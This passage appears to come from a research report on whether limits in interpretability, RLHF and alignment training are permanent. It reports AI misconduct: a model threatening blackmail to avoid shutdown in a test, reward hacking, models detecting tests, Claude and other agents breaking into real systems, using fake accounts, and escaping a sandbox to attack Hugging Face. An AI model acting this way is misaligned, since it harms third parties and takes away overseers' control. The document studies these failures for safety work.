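The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many directions, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in a. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to name what they have in common, such as legal contracts or insults.

Sparsity makes the result readable but less accurate. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text on Stanford's website, explains that researchers cannot drop it because the dictionary has more directions than h has numbers. An autoencoder free to use them all could learn to copy its input almost perfectly, which would explain nothing.

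### An error that larger dictionaries did not remove

Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted the error with

L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k),

where k is the number of active directions. Their constants give A(k) = 0.61·k^0.26, α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k and B(k) = 0.27·k^(−0.085). B is the asymptote, the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. The values below follow from the formula.

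| Directions in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 10 million | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 100 million | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 10 million directions, the asymptote B already accounts for about two thirds of the error in the middle column and three quarters in the last. Halving B would take about 3,500 times as many active directions (k), and the law holds only when k is small. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

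They fitted the law at a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The shape of a layer's activations predicted how much a larger dictionary helped at that layer. Zaher and colleagues then made 150 artificial datasets in which they could set two properties separately. The number of independent ways the points could vary determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature of the surface they lay on determined how much error was left at the largest dictionary size.

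Suppose a model arranges times of the week around a circle, and an autoencoder may use only one direction for each activation. With seven evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is 6.5% of the activation's squared length, and with 14 it is 1.7%. If the activations can vary in d independent ways, the error with n directions falls roughly as n^(−2/d). Doubling n then removes three quarters of the error when d is 1, but only 7% when d is 20.

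In this idealised case the error has no floor, because with enough directions every point has its own. But when d is 20, cutting the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as many directions, and a dictionary that size would be no easier to read than the original numbers. The "geometric wall" is therefore better understood as a practical limit on readable dictionaries than as a mathematical limit on all dictionaries. The level at which the error would plateau is also uncertain, because only a few layers had autoencoders in enough sizes to estimate it.

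In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues split the missing part into error that a linear function of the activation can predict and error that it cannot. Zaher and colleagues recount that, at the middle layers of Gemma 2, the part that was not linearly predictable stayed roughly constant while the dictionary grew tenfold.

Zaher and colleagues cite evidence that a model works noticeably worse without the missing part, which suggests that part isn't only noise. Replacing a layer's activation with the autoencoder's version can raise the model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at one layer typically made a model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through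 the network requires autoencoders at several layers, which may degrade the model further.

Bushnaq's figure is an extrapolation from scaling laws, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that finding the right curve for a given model is hard. But the approach is less misleading than reporting the change in loss on an ordinary scale, as researchers usually did. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes far more training. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, agreed with Bushnaq and proposed also measuring whether someone can state exactly when a direction will be active.

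### Autoencoders against simpler tools

An autoencoder with a large error could still be useful. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders and later concluded that the error had been a poor guide to their usefulness. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they admit that they didn't know how to infer what an autoencoder could do from a lower but still substantial error.

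They learned more from practical tasks. One was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, on which they reported results in March 2025. The simplest tool for this is a *linear probe*, which computes w·h + b from an activation and learns the weights w from labelled examples. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable directions to handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than an ordinary probe, because it would be less able to fit accidental features of the training examples. For the most part it did not, and the ordinary probes did better. Attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly.

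These results are strong evidence about which tool to use when someone knows what to look for and has labels, but weaker evidence about whether a network can be taken apart. A probe is trained to answer one question, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary without being trained for any particular question. Nanda's team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Autoencoders had helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model, and had revealed that models internally distinguish people and places they have information about from ones they don't.

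### Two changes of strategy

DeepMind's team abandoned complete reverse-engineering as its main goal partly because of the method and partly because of the networks themselves. The team was disappointed by the field's progress and wrote that the autoencoders' error "shows no signs of going away". When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the disabled part look unimportant. Models also now reason at length in writing and call other software, so an account of one pass through the network covers only a fraction of the computation.

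The other reasons concern priorities. Newer models show behaviour worth investigating immediately, such as recognising that they are being tested, and the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, preferably sooner. The team's leading example is a study by Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted this *steering vector* while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did not do better than this method.

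This success shows that partial understanding can be enough for a useful result, but it doesn't show that complete understanding is impossible. DeepMind's team accepts that more ambitious goals might be reached with time and investment.

Anthropic's team had also aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The first reasons he gives are about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. None of these reasons implies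 that decomposition has reached a limit.

Both teams nevertheless produced evidence about the older goal of complete decomposition by working on it for years, and DeepMind's disappointment deserves weight because the team had put so much work into autoencoders. Evidence from now on will be harder to interpret, because if complete decomposition advances slowly after 2026, one cause will be that fewer people are attempting it, as happened with neural networks in the 1970s. Some work continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include a new type of sparse autoencoder developed in the company's fellowship programme.

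Some researchers object to judging the goal by short-term results. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The history of AI gives some support to both views. Most of the plateaus covered earlier ended with a new method, but a researcher with no measure of progress cannot tell a promising new method from a bad one.

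Anthropic has also tried a different approach, translating activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warns that such a system can invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor.

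### Going back to neurons

Researchers who still want complete understanding have two main alternatives to autoencoders. One is to train a sparse network from the start, fixing most connections between neurons at zero so that each neuron's function is easier to trace. Gao is among the researchers pursuing this approach. DeepMind's team acknowledged some progress on networks designed to be interpretable but saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models. Unless a developer deploys such a network, researchers also have to show that what they learn from it applies to the network people use.

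The other alternative drops the assumption that neurons are unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its own evidence. Its author, Nick Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, had helped find the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced the idea of superposition. He now thinks InceptionV1's neurons looked incoherent because of flaws in the network's design and weak tools. When he improved the design without changing the network's size or training data, the share of readable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

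In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the apparent confusion to neurons whose original job has expanded to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

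Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The model contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents then described individual neurons, and another model used each description to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random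 text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a vague description would often pass too.

A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions are therefore informative, but the result covers only strong activations, so they are far from a complete substitute for the neurons.

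Bushnaq's conversion makes the 2.9% easier to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 is irreducible. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which increases the reducible part from 0.30 to about 0.36. A developer would need roughly three times the computing power to make up the difference, using the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The factor would be larger if the irreducible part were larger. Even so, simplifying the experts throughout the network appears to do less damage than Bushnaq estimated for one autoencoder at one layer. But the neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept had their exact values, and nobody had yet explained those neurons.

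In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested superposition by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

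Neurons have much the same practical weakness as autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviour that someone had trained into a model.

Model size may be a bigger problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, and repeats the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete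 account of each prediction therefore involves more parts as models grow. This may be a resource limit, since AI agents can describe neurons in bulk, but a person still has to make sense of the result.

### What would show that decomposition has a limit

Most of the evidence of a limit is about sparse autoencoders. The asymptote fitted to GPT-4 describes one autoencoder design at one layer, and Zaher and colleagues' results concern methods that add up a few fixed directions. Their artificial datasets partly test whether the method causes the limit. They generated the points from known surfaces, so the data has a short, exact description, apart from any noise they added. The error left by curvature therefore comes from the dictionary, and a method that could use curved parts might avoid it.

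The difficulties that DeepMind's team raised about compensating parts and long chains of reasoning would also hamper an explanation in terms of neurons, as would the growing number of neurons per token. These are reasons to expect the work to be hard, but they don't establish a level of understanding that no method could exceed.

A true ceiling on how well a network can be understood is hard even to define. A list of all the network's weights describes it completely and without error, but nobody can understand the list. Any true ceiling must therefore depend on a limit on the explanation, such as its length or the time a person has to read it, just as the ceiling on a prediction depends on the inputs. Someone who claims that networks cannot be fully understood has to say how long an explanation can be.

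With such a limit fixed, researchers could look for a floor on an explanation's error that doesn't depend on their current tools, by training the same network twice from different random starting points and measuring how much the two copies' predictions differ. An explanation that matched one copy's predictions at least as closely as the other copy did would have captured everything the training reliably produces. It might still miss quirks of one network, which could include the faults a safety auditor most needs to find.

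Researchers can test interpretability methods on behaviour they have planted in a model. In one exercise, which DeepMind's team recommends as a template, researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can count what each method misses and compare autoencoders, neurons and probes on equal terms. The main weakness is that a deliberately planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

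## Training models to behave well: whether its failures are permanent

Developers use *alignment training* to teach a pretrained model to behave as they intend. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Models still misbehave after such training, sometimes seriously, and researchers disagree about whether better training can fix this.

### Learning from comparisons

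RLHF has three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers, to reproduce those choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with high scores.

In the usual version of the second step, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

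P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. A lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a lead of three points means 95%. The reward model learns the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. This is useful because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write one or state a rule for it.

In the third step, developers often limit the model's *divergence* from its starting point. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing.

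### Ten problems called fundamental

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted 23 problems into 13 tractable and 10 fundamental ones. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, so their fundamental problems are method ceilings rather than true ceilings.

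One tractable problem is that evaluators make careless mistakes, which better working conditions and checks can reduce. Another is that evaluators may not see everything that matters, but developers can give them a better view. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of towards the object, because evaluators watching a flat image could not tell the difference.

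One of the fundamental problems is that people cannot judge difficult work. In one study, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Another fundamental problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. Casper and colleagues argue that this is always possible when the reward model is imperfect.

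The label "fundamental" is looser than it sounds. Casper and colleagues describe three of the ten problems they call fundamental as marginal cases. They write that better sampling can and should reduce two of these, both of which concern failures in situations unlike the training examples.

One of the ten does look like a true ceiling, because people disagree about which answers are better and no single score can satisfy all of them. In three studies, evaluators agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Suppose two people agree on 70% of pairs of answers, and the same share q of people prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 70% when q is about 82%. A perfect reward model that saw only the two answers would therefore predict a person's choice about 82% of the time, or less often if some pairs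 divide people more evenly than others. Removing careless choices or knowing who was choosing would raise that ceiling.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a model is optimised harder against an imperfect reward. Because human judgments would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and used the large one to check the results. The smaller model's score is the *proxy reward*, and the large model's score is treated as the *true reward*.

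One method was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Given ten answers, a small reward model chose "A sponge". Given 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the true reward on this one later recovered, but the average true reward over many questions rose smoothly and then fell.

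For best-of-n sampling, the average true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α measures how fast optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit disappears. The reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 throughout.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward if β = 0.25 | True reward if β = 0.125 |
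|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With β at 0.25, choosing among more than about 148 answers makes the result worse. Halving β doubles the peak's height and moves the peak to d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

In the experiments, β fell steadily as the reward model grew. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β·ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In this formula, α was nearly the same for every reward model and only β fell, so larger reward models had later and higher peaks. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. The ceiling therefore came from the reward model, although the experiments compared only two language models.

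Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to n = 60,000.

Two kinds of error explain the shape of the curve. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent bell-curve noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. Such noise makes the true reward rise more slowly but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

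New comparisons of the model's latest answers should therefore raise the ceiling. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·ln k to the true reward. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. These methods' results, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as those of reinforcement learning.

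### How much do more comparisons help?

When Gao and colleagues used fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. The limit was therefore partly a lack of data, as in the object-detection experiments.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

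σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. If K is large and pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ. If pM is a million, it is 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. The curve has no asymptote, so this is a resource limit, but pushing it back takes very large resources. The proof assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer. A reward model that learned general principles would break that assumption, so the bound does not apply to every possible reward model.

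Both studies treat the large reward model's scores as the truth, so neither covers the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. A reward model that perfectly predicted the judgments of the evaluators who watched the robot hand would still have rewarded the hand for looking as if it had reached the object.

### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

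Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This was enough for a chatbot but not for a system that can send emails. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction, about how an AI acts in a story like the one in the test. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test was not named Claude.

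Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and measured how often it used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
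| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an AI refusing a temptation very like the one in the test, yet the rate fell by only a third, to 15%. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that training could not lower it further. Adding reasons cut the rate to about 3% with a similar amount of data, so 15% was a ceiling of training on refusals alone.

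The result for advice training, in the last row, is the most informative because the training looks so unlike the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only advises them. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

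The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each reply to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted when a small Claude model later underwent reinforcement learning.

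No person compares answers when Claude revises its own advice, so this part of the training is not RLHF. The result fits the 2023 claim that some failures need a different method. However, Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their techniques would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged doing so.

### Ten failures and ten fixes

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have since automated the search for better training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten failures to correct, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed training methods for open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use one processor for about half an hour.

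For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks. Their score was the geometric mean of the fraction of possible improvement achieved on each, so failing to improve any one of them reduced the score to zero. The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure secret, and the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better in almost all of a further set of simulated conversations. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on a single kind of test.

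For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

The ten successes are good evidence that these failures were not permanent features of the small models, but weaker evidence about alignment training in general, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks and models that had room to improve on them. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although the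 test was too small to show that these drops were real.

A second experiment was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt used only 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The scores alone don't show whether a little well-chosen data achieves most of what the full training does or the audit misses much of what the full training adds.

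### Failures outside the tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given it access. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It also found that the biased reasoning involved was less common in newer models, and suggests that updated training is the reason.

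The UK AI Security Institute observed similar behaviour in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

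Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly. They differ from Lindsey mainly in emphasis, since they showed that some training does carry over and expect more of it to help further.

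Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately flawed training runs, an examination of how the models were trained, and alignment tests. It lists limitations of this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

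Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither.

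If models have caused little harm because they could not do much, their safety record is weak evidence that the training works, and that record will become less relevant as they grow more capable.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who also contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, made a related argument in a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considered current models fairly well aligned but thought developers had not yet faced the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors and training agents on long real-world tasks where gaining power helps them succeed. If he is right, success with today's models is weak evidence that the same methods will work later. The incidents of 2026 do not directly confirm this forecast about future training, because people could recognise that behaviour as wrong once they saw it.

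### What the tests for a ceiling can show here

The table applies the distinction between kinds of limit to five of the problems that Casper and colleagues called fundamental.

| Problem | What has happened since 2023 | Likely kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult work | Still open | Method ceiling for human feedback; unknown for other methods |
| Models exploit an imperfect reward | Better reward models and more data delay it, but it continues | Method ceiling and resource limit |
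| Models fail in situations unlike training | Reasons and varied data help, but serious failures continue | Method ceiling of narrow training |
| Trained agents tend to seek power | Small models improved on benchmarks | Unknown for capable agents |
| One reward cannot represent people who disagree | Still true | True ceiling for a single shared score |

Changing the training method has given the clearest results. It lowered misbehaviour well below the levels that older training had reached, so those levels weren't true ceilings. Disagreement about how models should behave doesn't explain the remaining failures, because hardly anyone wants a model to blackmail an engineer.

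Humans are an existence proof that intelligence and good behaviour can go together, because many people resist the temptation to cheat even when nobody is watching. But no person has been far more capable than everyone who might supervise them, so the human example supports optimism about systems of roughly human ability and leaves more capable ones uncertain. There is no general proof that training models to behave well is impossible, and the formal results that come closest need separate treatment.

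Researchers have begun looking for substitutes for human judgment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using language models to work on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising models that are smarter than people. Progress on this problem is harder to measure than progress on the ten failures, because a fallible human judge may not notice what is wrong with a solution.

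That difficulty is one important difference from speech and vision. A speech researcher could compare a transcript with a recording, and errors in the official transcript were usually small and correctable. Alignment has no equally trusted score. Casper and colleagues point out that if developers use human approval for both training and testing, the same mistakes can affect both. With automated tests, a model may recognise the test, or developers may train on material too similar to it. The failure rate can therefore fall because the model behaves better or because the test has become less reliable. Reading the model's reasoning may not show which, since OpenAI found, as Lindsey notes, that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

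The task also changes as models become more capable. Claude's chat training became inadequate when Claude began to use tools, whereas better speech recognisers did not make telephone conversations harder to transcribe. Longer tasks also require greater reliability at each step. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step (an invented figure), it will take at least one harmful action in about 1% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 10,000-step tasks. A model could therefore become more reliable at every step and still cause more harm as its tasks get longer, and a graph of incidents would make steady progress look like a plateau or a decline.

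Long tasks slow the research as well. The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and finding them reliably could take many runs of that length. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

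## Proofs that alignment or oversight must fail, and what they assume

Researchers have proved that several ways of aligning or supervising AI systems must fail, but each proof, like the perceptron theorems, covers only a stated class of systems under stated assumptions. Four such results concern checking programs for safety, training away bad behaviour, false statements by language models, and debates between models.

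### No procedure can check every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to AI. For any program T, someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people could also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none has.

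*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved or disproved by November 2026. Running the program for a million steps reveals no problem.

Anyone can confirm that such a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe, but running it without incident, for however long, can't confirm that it never will. Pérez-Acle also shows that for any checker that approves only safe programs, one can write a safe program that it will never approve. This program searches for its own approval by the checker and opens the safe if it finds it. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the checker can never approve it, and the search never ends.

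These proofs apply to a single procedure that has to work for all programs, so they don't prevent people from proving that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with abstract machines that have only five internal states, about 40 of which seemed to run forever although nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the question with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. The general problem is still undecidable, but that doesn't rule out an answer for a finite list of machines.

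### Building only what can be checked

A proof can cover infinitely many runs of a program without checking each one. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Suppose a payment program starts with a positive balance and refuses any payment larger than the balance. No step can make the balance negative, so the account is never overdrawn, however long the program runs.

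Developers could therefore restrict themselves to programs they can check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the whole system always halts. In one of their designs, a "judge" program checks each output, and a filter replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. One pass through a neural network always ends, so the judge always gets an output to check. If the model runs in a loop as an agent, the number of steps must also be limited. Melo and colleagues accept that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people value.

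A time limit makes safety decidable, because a checker can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would. A memory limit also makes safety decidable in principle, but a computer with m bits of memory has up to 2^m states, far too many to examine one by one in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected the restriction to checkable programs because a superintelligence useful for problems like epidemics would have to be able to run any program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) adds that developers may not choose the safe designs. It uses attendance at AI conferences to estimate a 91% chance that the first general AI will not have been designed for safety from the ground up. Conference attendance is a poor basis for that estimate, and computability theory doesn't determine what developers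 choose. The worry about their choices is still reasonable, since today's language models are trained rather than assembled from proven parts.

Developers can instead try to prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Kang and Kim list four ways such a proof could still leave people unsafe: the program that checks the proof has a bug, the underlying mathematical theory is inconsistent, the formal definition of safety misses what people meant, or the deployed system differs from the one in the proof. They illustrate the danger with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure, and a proof that left out the registry would not have helped.

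### Behaviour that training makes rare

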